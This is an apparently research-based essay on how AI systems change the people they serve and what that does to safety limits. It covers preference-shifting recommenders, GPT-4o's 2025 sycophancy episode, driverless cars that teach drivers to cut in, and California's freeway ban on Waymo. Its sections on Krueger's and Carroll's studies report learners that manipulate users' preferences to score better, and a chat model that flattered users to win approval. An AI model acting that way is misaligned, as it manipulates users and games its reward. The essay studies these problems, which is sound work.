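By the sixth month the feed is entirely sensational, yet the service has stayed within its limit at every deployment. Waiting for people to adjust helped the lender, but it makes matters worse here, because once viewers have fully adjusted to any feed, w equals a and nobody is dissatisfied. The two-argument risk R(a, a) is then zero for every a, so every feed counts as safe.

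This problem affects limits defined by what people want. A default or an injury is the same event whatever the person has come to like, but dissatisfaction depends on current wants, which the service can change. The service in the example kept moving to the edge of what its viewers would currently accept, though changing their tastes was not its objective.

### Learners that profit from shifting their own data

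Some learning algorithms change their users because their training rewards them for making users easier to predict or please. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when this happens. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change the readers "hidden" if the learner does not act on it. They show that changing the training method can cause the learner to start acting on a hidden incentive, even if it is still scored the same way.

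In the simplest simulated test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary training produced learners that predicted zero, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often came to predict more than 0.5 despite the immediate loss of accuracy, because those that had made their own next round easier scored well when the best were selected for copying.

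Training a system to care only about its immediate reward is an obvious safeguard, but it can fail. Krueger and colleagues tested it with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward but raises the next one, so a short-sighted agent should never learn to cooperate. In three of five runs, however, the standard Q-learning algorithm settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it was set to give future rewards no weight. An agent that cooperated on one move had usually cooperated on the move before, so the algorithm credited the current move with a reward produced by the previous one.

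Another experiment simulated a news service whose readers became more interested in whatever topic it put first, and used the service more when the top story suited them better. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made readers' interests change faster and further. This effect appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive to change readers' interests. The simulated readers were designed to be changeable, so the experiment shows that the training method can amplify such change, but not how changeable real readers are.

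As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that any change one learner made would benefit another. This "context swapping" removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the two simple tests but did not work in the news simulation.

### Estimating and penalising changes in preference

A designer can also try to predict how a policy would change its users and penalise unwanted changes, instead of removing the incentive. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this before deployment. The method represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and an item as another list, x. The product x·u gives the item's value to the user. The method has four steps.

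1. Train a model on records of what past recommenders showed people and what they chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so it learns by predicting the next choice, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
2. Simulate the new policy. The model estimates a user's preferences, the policy proposes items, and the model simulates a choice and adds it to the history. Repeating this many times shows where the policy would take people's preferences.
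3. Define "safe shifts", which are changes in preference that the designer is willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, with no change at all. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning the preferences the user would develop if a recommender showed items at random.
4. Measure the distance from the safe shifts and penalise it during training. The distance is the value of the chosen items under the preferences the policy produces, minus their value under the safe preferences. If a user has come to value an item at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 without the policy's influence, that choice adds 0.7.

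All the results come from simulation. Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted policy, which maximises immediate engagement, with a long-horizon policy, which maximises engagement over time. They then added the penalty to the long-horizon policy. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured against three sets of preferences.

| Policy | By the preferences it produced | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
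|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy scores highest on engagement, the first column. It did this by shifting users' preferences towards ones that made their choices more predictable, and the items it led them to choose had negative value on the other two measures. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built the simulation so that a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they say that not all real settings will have this property.

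For these figures, the researchers used the simulated users' true dynamics, which a real designer would not have. When they used the learned model for both training and evaluation, it still ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the value of the unpenalised policy's items by natural preferences at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. Designers may be able to use an estimate with the wrong sign to choose between two policies if the ranking is right, but they can't use it to certify that a policy meets a limit. The method also has to predict how users will respond to a policy they have never encountered, so it works best when past recommenders were varied.

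### Who decides which changes are safe?

Someone has to choose the baseline, and that choice determines which preference changes are penalized. If the baseline is a user's initial preferences, the penalty discourages the system from teaching users anything. A baseline of natural shifts, meaning those that occur under a random recommender, allows people to change, but a random recommender still influences them. It draws on a catalogue, so whoever decides what the catalogue contains helps decide which changes count as natural.

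Carroll and colleagues reply that designers already make such a choice. Designing a system to maximise engagement puts no penalty on changing users, even if the system completely overwrites their preferences. Combining several imperfect baselines is a way to hedge, and makes the choice explicit. They also describe their list of safe shifts as cautious and incomplete, so a policy that departs from them needs investigation but isn't necessarily harmful. They accept that this will penalise some safe policies, and that their measures don't fully capture what is good for users.

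This answers the claim that leaving preferences out of the objective is neutral. It leaves open who should choose the baseline and how to settle a disagreement between baselines. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives reason to doubt that a better formula would settle these questions. It extends the Markov decision process so that the system's actions can change the person's reward function, so the person can judge the same event differently at different times. It then compares eight natural definitions of serving such a person and finds that each can either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

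Krueger and colleagues would avoid part of the problem by giving the system no incentive to change people's preferences. They say this is often better than giving it an incentive to preserve those preferences, because it leaves room for changes that come from good arguments or evidence. But a system without an incentive to change preferences can still influence them. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, even the short-sighted policy shifted users' preferences, though less than the long-horizon one.

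### Chat assistants trained on approval

Chat assistants also learn from their users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

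The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the main signal "had been holding sycophancy in check".

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations before the general release missed the problem, but that some testers felt the model was slightly "off". The company released the update anyway because of good results in A/B tests, which compare how groups of users react to different versions and so can't detect a fault that users like.

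The case is field evidence that a model can win users' approval while getting worse by its developer's standards. It is much weaker evidence that users were steering the model or that the model changed what they wanted. People with fixed preferences might also give flattery a thumbs-up, and three days is a short time to change what people want. OpenAI's explanation covers the training signals but includes no measurement of users' preferences before and after the update.

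OpenAI's remedy in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was to revise how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with advice that people enjoy at first and regret later. It would not help if the assistant had changed what satisfies them, because a user who had come to depend on praise would still report being satisfied months later. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the policy with the longer horizon changed its users more.

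## Can a cautious machine make people behave more dangerously?

For a driverless car, the cautious fallback is usually to give way. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* that if a car always gives way, drivers may learn to push in front of it, and the road may become more dangerous than it would be with a less accommodating car.

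### How drivers learn to push ahead

In the model, a human driver and a driverless car repeatedly meet where both would like to go first. Each either yields or pushes ahead. The car's policy, a, is the probability that it yields, and h is the share of human drivers who yield. Human drivers form habits from the rewards they experience, where reward is distance covered minus fuel used. Only the cars can estimate the probability of a crash, because they can pool data from the whole fleet.

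Zhang and colleagues divide encounters into four types. Their example of Type A is an intersection with stop signs, where a driver who goes out of turn delays everyone and may hit a car that is crossing normally. The numbers for all four types come from a different setting, a simulation of two vehicles on a narrow paved road with gravel at the sides. These are the Type A values:

| Outcome | Reward for yielding | Reward for pushing ahead | Probability of a crash |
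|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 65.51 | – | 0.00078 |
| One yields, one pushes ahead | 17.93 | 96.80 | 0.00109 |
| Both push ahead | – | −69.23 | 0.00147 |

Pushing ahead pays best against a car that yields, and yielding pays best against a car that pushes ahead. Game theorists call this structure "chicken". If the car yields with probability a, a driver who yields gains, compared with one who pushes ahead,

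87.16 − 118.45a.

Zhang and colleagues consider three standard rules for how habits change. Drivers may copy others who are doing better, switch to a choice that beats the average, or switch to a choice that beats their current one. Under each rule or any mixture of them, the number of drivers who yield rises when this expression is positive and falls when it is negative.

This implies Lemma 1 of the paper. If the car always yields, a is 1 and the expression is −31.29 however many drivers currently yield, so the share who yield falls towards zero. Eventually one side pushes ahead in every encounter, and the probability of a crash settles at 0.00109. In the simulation, 90% of drivers yielded at first, which gives a crash probability of 0.00081. The risk therefore rises by about a third, although the car's policy never changes.

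### What if the car sometimes pushes ahead?

Drivers have no reason to prefer either choice when the expression above is zero, which happens at a ≈ 0.74. Zhang and colleagues call this value L. If the car and the drivers all yield with probability L, neither side can gain by changing, and the result is a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium. By the paper's formula, the probability of a crash is then

L² × 0.00078 + 2L(1 − L) × 0.00109 + (1 − L)² × 0.00147 ≈ 0.00095.

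This is safer than always yielding, even though both sides push ahead in 7% of encounters, because both yield in 54% of them.

Zhang and colleagues' own method does better. It looks for the combination of a and h with the highest total reward, subject to a limit on crash risk, among the combinations at which drivers' habits have stopped changing. For Type A, the best combination is that all drivers yield and the car yields with probability L. To bring drivers to this point and keep them there, the car follows the rule

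a = L − G(1 − h),

where G is a positive constant. With G = 1, if 10% of drivers start pushing ahead, the car yields in 64% of encounters instead of 74%. Pushing ahead then pays less, drivers return to yielding, and the car becomes more accommodating again. The paper proves that this process converges under any mixture of the three habit rules.

Once it has converged, the probability of a crash is about 0.00086, a fifth lower than with a car that always yields. Total reward per encounter rises from 114.7 to 126.7. But human drivers' average reward falls from 96.8 to 52.9, while the driverless car's rises from 17.9 to 73.8.

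The rule also tolerates some error in L. If the fleet's estimate were 0.05 too high, a car that always yielded at the estimated rate would eventually lead every driver to push ahead. With the correction and G = 1, only 5% of drivers would push ahead.

The guarantee covers only the level at which risk settles. At the start of the Type A simulation, 90% of drivers yield and the car yields in 64% of encounters. With these values, the paper's formula gives a crash probability of 0.00093, which is above the limit of 0.0009. The method therefore lacks anytime safety. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that early effects can matter for safety, but leave them to future work.

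The transition is harder if drivers have already learned that they can push ahead of a cautious fleet. The table applies the same formula to cars that yield at a constant rate, after drivers have fully adjusted to them.

| How often the car yields | What drivers learn to do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Push ahead | 0.00109 |
| 90% | Push ahead | 0.00113 |
| 80% | Push ahead | 0.00117 |
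| 70% | Yield | 0.00087 |
| 40% | Yield | 0.00097 |
| 0% | Yield | 0.00109 |

Suppose a system that explores safely starts by yielding 100% of the time, with a limit of 0.0011 on the probability of a crash. Each small reduction in yielding raises the risk, even if the system waits for drivers to adjust, so it can go no lower than about 97%. The 70% policy is much safer, but SafeOpt would never reach it because it would have to pass through policies that break the limit. Risk also drops suddenly at 74%, so no bound on steepness holds there. Deploying the 70% policy directly would break the limit too, because the probability of a crash would be 0.00120 until drivers began to yield again.

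### When always yielding is safest

The four types differ in which outcomes carry the most reward and the least risk. The last column shows the lowest risk any policy can reach in the model once drivers' habits have settled.

| Type and example | Both yield | One pushes ahead | Both push ahead | Lowest settled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop-sign intersection | 0.00078 | 0.00109 | 0.00147 | 0.00086 |
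| B: narrow road with falling rocks | 0.00147 | 0.00134 | 0.00172 | 0.00134 |
| C: lane change | 0.00058 | 0.00073 | 0.00150 | 0.00073 |
| D: lane change at high speed | 0.00057 | 0.00044 | 0.00077 | 0.00044 |

In Types B and D, the safest outcome is for one side to push ahead and the other to yield. Two polite drivers on the narrow road spend longer under the falling rocks while they settle who goes first, and at high speed, slowing down to let someone in can cause a crash. A car that always yields produces the safest outcome in both types because it leads drivers to push ahead.

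In theory, Type C resembles Type A because the risk is lowest when both yield. But in the simulated version, a driver who meets a car that pushes ahead earns almost as much by pushing (40.31) as by yielding (40.79). The car would have to push ahead in about 99% of encounters before drivers learned to yield, and the gain in safety would be negligible. Always yielding is therefore clearly worse in only one of the four simulated cases.

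A fleet also has to identify the type of encounter correctly. If it treated Type B as Type A and taught drivers to yield, the settled risk would rise from 0.00134 to 0.00146.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

**The table is symmetric.** The model gives a one-sided encounter the same crash risk whether the human or the car pushes ahead. Lemma 1 doesn't need this assumption, because it uses only the drivers' rewards. But the claim that always yielding is more dangerous depends on the risk figures, particularly on whether it is riskier for the human to push ahead while the car yields than for both to yield. If a driverless car brakes faster and more reliably than a person, it may be no riskier, in which case drivers would become ruder without making the road more dangerous.

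The simulation can't settle this question because it does not model collisions between the two vehicles. In a 2022 extended version of the paper, Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues explain that a simulated vehicle risks crashing when it is on the gravel and moving too fast.

**Drivers are short-sighted.** In Type A, pushing ahead of a car that yields gains a driver 31.29 and adds 0.00031 to the probability of a crash. A driver who knew this and bore the whole risk herself would keep yielding if avoiding a crash was worth more to her than about 1,500 encounters in which both sides yield, as it presumably is for many drivers. The result therefore requires drivers to be unaware of the added risk or to discount it heavily. Zhang and colleagues argue that crashes are too rare for people to learn their probability from experience, and that people who have crashed may stop driving. This is plausible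 for real roads, where crashes are far rarer than in the simulation, which has one in every 900 encounters.

**The populations are very large, and drivers' habits depend only on encounters with driverless cars.** Large numbers remove chance fluctuations and stop any one driver from influencing the fleet. Assuming large populations seems fairly harmless, since the simulations also covered random samples of 1,000 pairs. Leaving out encounters between human drivers matters more. If 10% of cars always yielded and nobody could tell which they were, the share of human drivers who yield would fall only from about 74% to 71% with the Type A rewards, because most encounters would still be with other humans. If drivers can recognise driverless cars, they can form a separate habit for them, and Lemma 1 would apply to that habit even when such cars are rare.

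### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports the closest experimental test, two preregistered experiments with 4,171 people in total. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A program made the partner's choices in every case, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a bot and others that it was a human. For some participants, the program always cooperated.

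In the first experiment, participants' cooperation with bots that always cooperated declined over the rounds relative to their cooperation with supposed humans who behaved identically. This supports the idea that people exploit accommodating machines more than accommodating people. But in every round, participants cooperated more with these bots than with partners who chose at random. Cooperation showed no sign of the complete collapse that Lemma 1 predicts, although ten rounds may be too few to show one.

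Afterwards, each participant played with a real person. Those who had been paired with a bot had about half the odds of cooperating with this new partner as those who thought they had been playing with a human. Zhang and colleagues' model does not include this spillover. If the spillover also occurs on roads, habits that drivers learn around driverless cars could affect how they treat each other.

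People's willingness to exploit machines also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared people in Japan and the United States. In its trust game, the first player could take a risk by cooperating. The second player then chose between 70 points for each player and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first. In the United States, 75% of second players shared the points with a human but 34% did so with an AI agent. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Japanese participants who exploited the AI also reported more guilt, 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6 compared with 0.7 among Americans. A driving policy tested in one country may therefore provoke a different reaction in another.

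The American data came from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), which found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but were less willing to return the cooperation. According to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the pattern held in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants. The comparison with Japan used single-round versions of the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, so it measured how people treat an unfamiliar machine, whereas Lemma 1 is about what people learn from repeated encounters.

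Zhang and colleagues rely on two older experiments, which support their argument less directly than they suggest. The first, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019) by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Participants cooperated about ten percentage points less if they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. The difference was not significant in the first round but appeared in the second. Telling another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot as a human had no effect. However, these bots rewarded cooperation and punished prolonged defection, so the result shows a bias against machines, not what happens when a machine always gives way.

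The second study, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), had groups of 16 people play 30 rounds of a game in which each could pay to benefit their neighbours in a network. Some groups also contained bots that always cooperated. Zhang and colleagues describe people as exploiting these bots until most chose to defect. But cooperation also fell in groups without bots, from 65.1% to 36.4%, and adding the bots did not materially change the decline. The participants did not know that they were playing with bots. The experiment therefore shows that unconditional cooperation failed to stop the decline, but it does not show that it caused the decline. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% in groups where the bots cooperated and also offered people the chance to cut ties with defectors.

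Another experiment used the game of chicken, as Zhang and colleagues' model does. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023), Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis had people remotely drive robotic vehicles towards each other. The study's dataset, *Chicken game with safety assistance*, covers 300 participants in 150 groups. Sony CSL, a research laboratory involved in the study, reports that automatic braking made people give way more often, while automatic steering led them to pursue their own interests and stopped them from taking turns. The effect persisted after the assistance was switched off. A follow-up by Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), found that a more realistic setting encouraged give-and-take, but automatic steering outweighed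 this benefit.

The two experiments suggest that safety features can change behaviour in opposite directions, and that the resulting habits can remain after the features are gone. In both, the assistance was in the participant's own vehicle, so they don't show how people treat someone else's cautious car.

### How drivers behave around driverless cars

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) provide the most direct evidence from public roads in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They used recordings from the cars of Waymo, which tests and operates driverless cars in several American cities. From 25,906 short driving scenes, they extracted 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human-driven vehicle nearby.

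| Measure | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers typically left about 2 m less space in front of the Waymo car, as one would expect if they were relying on it to yield. But the smallest and most dangerous gaps were rarer in front of it. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest this may be because the car slows down reliably.

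They also found that drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car were going a median of 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for drivers who cut in front of human-driven vehicles. They interpret this as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo car to make room. But a car that is faster than the one behind it is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous. In 91% of these cut-ins, the Waymo car was not closing on the vehicle in front when that vehicle entered the lane. The data are therefore stronger evidence of a difference in driving behaviour than of an increase in crash risk.

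The reason for the difference is also uncertain. Some drivers may exploit the car deliberately, and others may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably. Alhuraish and colleagues could not observe intentions, and they note that differences in traffic density and the Waymo car's larger following gap may have affected the results. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) identifies a similar problem in other vehicle recordings. Driverless cars are often recorded at different speeds in different places, so part of any apparent difference between them and human drivers may come from the roads.

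Alhuraish and colleagues cite earlier studies that support the same conclusion. In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues (2022), participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an automated vehicle. Two other studies found that people follow automated vehicles at shorter distances than they follow human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues also cite Millard-Ball (2018), who used game theory, not observations of pedestrians, to predict that people on foot will take the right of way from a car that always yields.

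None of this shows that drivers change over time, which is the central claim of Lemma 1. Comparing two kinds of car during the same period cannot separate a learned habit from an immediate response. Testing the lemma would require tracking drivers as they encountered more driverless cars, and according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), such data do not exist at scale.

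*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) assumes that human drivers are certain a driverless car will yield and that another human will not. In the model, they cut into gaps in front of driverless cars that they would otherwise leave alone, and the resulting braking spreads into traffic jams. The effect is worst when about 45% of vehicles are driverless, because encounters that drivers can exploit are most frequent then. The model covers traffic flow, not the number of crashes, and the Waymo recordings can't confirm its assumption that drivers are certain about who will yield.

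Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that driverless cars keep at least 2 m of additional space from vehicles that might cut in. This would help if drivers' behaviour stayed the same. But if drivers are responding to the car's caution, a larger buffer could encourage them to cut in more often or more closely. The 2 m figure is the measured difference in gaps and is not adjusted for this effect. Alhuraish and colleagues also ask whether driverless cars should be a little less predictable so that drivers find them harder to exploit. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' proposal that the car should sometimes push ahead, which regulators would have to permit.

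## What happens when regulators move the limits in response?

A regulator can change which policies are lawful even if their risk stays the same, while borrowers, viewers and drivers can change how risky a policy is. Waymo's freeway service in California is a well-documented case because the company expanded it in stages and the regulator's responses are on record.

### A year on California's freeways

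Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On November 21, 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) expanded the area where Waymo could operate. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes the old area as the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and mainly the city of Los Angeles. The new area includes San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with another state regulator.

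The first recorded problems of 2026 were in Arizona. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account to the federal road-safety agency, lists six events in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones on Phoenix freeways. A Waymo committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars handled closures. On April 28, California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

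In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars to update their software. It reported that freeway operations began to resume on June 25, but *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The last three probably involved the three cars that entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, which KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places in the same week. About a day later, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass two police cars weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

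On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". By the time the order became public on November 17, Waymo had also stopped using freeways in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 20 the company announced two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Waymo had already corrected the cars' response to people directing traffic by hand. As of November 30 it had no software fix for closed lanes, and its remedy was to stay off freeways.

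### What the new rules let the regulator restrict

Under California's 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2023, cars run by Waymo's competitor Cruise blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to take Cruise off the road entirely, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet.

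The rules of April 2026 add intermediate measures. According to the text adopted by the California DMV, the department can now

- reduce the number of cars in an area,
- restrict where they drive, on what type of road and in what weather,
- shorten their operating hours, or
- require a test driver or support worker on board.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also mentions limits on speed. The department normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The November order restricted Waymo's service on one type of road and left the rest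 running.

The rules also implement a 2024 law that lets local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars by sending a message to the companies that run them. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave the area. Some limits can therefore change during a trip, for reasons unrelated to how the cars behave.

### Permission and physical risk

A freeway trip's probability of injuring a road worker does not depend on whether the trip is lawful. Under the order of November 11, a trip that was legal on November 10 was illegal two days later, but its physical risk was the same because the order did not change how the software would behave at a closed lane. In the weeks before the order, the cars repeatedly entered closed lanes while they had permission to use freeways.

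To explore safely, a system must keep its risk after people have adjusted, R(a, a), at or below α, and its policy a must be one the regulator currently permits. Evidence about one condition is weak evidence about the other. Complying with the regulator's limits may not even lower the total risk, because passengers who would have used a freeway now take longer trips on surface streets, where cars meet more pedestrians.

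Losing permission also limits the data a company can collect. Paoletto reports that Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. These tests can show whether the new software recognises cones, but they reveal less about how a car with nobody at the wheel copes after making a mistake.

### Why a jump has no finite sensitivity

Averaging over many people can smooth a reaction, but a single regulator's decision has nothing to smooth it.

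Suppose a regulator allows freeway trips as long as they make up no more than 30% of a company's service, and bans them all above that share. Let a be the share, and let permission be 1 if freeway trips are allowed and 0 if they are not. A finite sensitivity γ would require

change in permission ≤ γ · |a − a′|

for every pair of policies. Shares of 29.5% and 30.5% differ by 0.01, but permission changes by 1 between them, so γ must be at least 100. For 29.95% and 30.05%, it must be at least 1,000. Whatever value of γ someone proposes, two policies on either side of the threshold and less than 1/γ apart will violate the inequality. Guarantees that require bounded sensitivity therefore do not cover this reaction.

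The graded measures in the 2026 rules make the jumps smaller. A company that would once have lost everything may now lose only access to freeways or half its fleet in one area. But the inequality fails for a jump of any size, because the distance between the two policies can shrink to zero without the jump shrinking to zero.

Real regulators rarely publish a threshold like 30%. They more often respond to events, and after a serious incident they may forbid what they allowed the day before. Their reaction therefore depends on the service's history as well as its current policy, and the basic distribution map does not account for that history.

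The delay before a regulator reacts also varies widely. The DMV published its first draft of the new rules in August 2024 and adopted them 20 months later, but its freeway order took effect about two days after the Burlingame incident. A company that waited a few months after each expansion and saw no response could not assume that none was coming.

Restrictions are slow to reverse. If a lender returns to its old cut-off, borrowers gradually return to their old habits, but a driverless-car company that returns to its old level of service must still satisfy the regulator to get its permit back. The Assembly paper gives the example of Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV soon revoked the company's permit. Federal investigators later noted that Pony.ai had corrected the faulty code immediately, but it did not regain the permit until late 2022,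 and then only with a safety driver on board.

### How growth alone can cost a permit

As a hypothetical example, suppose the company's software never gets worse and its cars enter a closed lane once in every 200,000 trips on average, with each incident independent of the others. At 1,000 trips a day, the first incident comes after 200 days on average, and at 10,000 trips a day it comes after 20.

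| Trips a day | Average wait for the first incident | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Chance of at least two in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 days | 14% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 20 days | 78% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 2 days | over 99% | over 99% |

A regulator who responds to repeated incidents would probably leave the smallest service alone and restrict the largest within days, although a passenger or a road worker faces the same risk per trip in both. The regulator may be right, since the largest service sends 100 times as many cars into closed lanes.

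When a regulator limits the number of incidents, the allowed risk per trip falls as the service grows. A limit of one incident every 30 days on average allows one per 30,000 trips for a service with 1,000 trips a day, and one per 300,000 for a service ten times as large. The software in the example meets the first limit but not the second. To grow tenfold without more incidents, the company must make each trip ten times safer.

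The chance of keeping the permit does change smoothly with the number of trips, even though the permit itself does not. If the regulator acts on the first incident, the chance of still having permission after t days at n trips a day is

exp(−nt / 200,000).

A method could use this formula to limit the probability of losing the permit, but only for a short time. The chance of keeping the permit falls below 90% after 21 days at 1,000 trips a day, and after two days at 10,000 trips a day.

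Waymo's incidents were not independent. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, seven Bay Area cars made the same kind of mistake on another day, and three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. Cars that run the same software are likely to fail in the same way at the same closure. If incidents in the example always involved three cars, the smallest service would run for 600 days on average before its first one, and the regulator would then see three failures at once. A long period without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a fleet than it would be for the same number of independent drivers.

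Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, and Rivers' figures show 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days up to November 9. That is roughly one incident per 260,000 trips across all trips, but the rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many trips never use a freeway. Without public monthly counts of freeway trips, it isn't possible to tell whether the risk per trip was rising or a larger service simply produced more incidents.

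### Did the limit move, or did the evidence arrive?

One interpretation is that the DMV tightened the limit in response to what companies did on the road. Before April 2026 it had acted against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, and it had hesitated to suspend Cruise in August 2023. Closing one type of road to a company is much milder than suspending its permit, so the DMV may now be willing to act on weaker evidence. In that case the limit became stricter in practice even if the official standard stayed about the same. The burden of proof also shifted, because a company gets a permit by certifying that its own tests have satisfied it that its cars are safe, whereas Waymo has to satisfy the DMV before it can return to the freeways.

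But Waymo's freeway rides cannot have caused the new rules, because the DMV published its first draft more than a year before those rides began. The Assembly paper traces parts of the rules to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, and compares the new measures to the fleet reduction that Cruise accepted. For Waymo, much of the change was closer to drift, or to a reaction to someone else's policy. A company that measures only the effects of its own deployments would not anticipate this kind of change.

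The other interpretation is that the DMV enforced an existing standard. The earlier rules allowed it to suspend a permit immediately if the cars' performance showed they were unsafe for the public. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules treats monitoring after a permit is granted as a central part of oversight, through regular data reports and requests for information about incidents. A spokesman told KQED that the November incidents had occurred despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. On this interpretation, the DMV gave Waymo's repair a chance to work and acted when it had evidence that the repair had failed.

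The second interpretation fits the November order better, because the order cites repeated entries into construction zones, which would have been dangerous under any version of the rules. The first interpretation helps explain why the DMV could respond with a freeway ban, whereas its only formal options for Cruise had been suspension and revocation.

### What a learner should conclude

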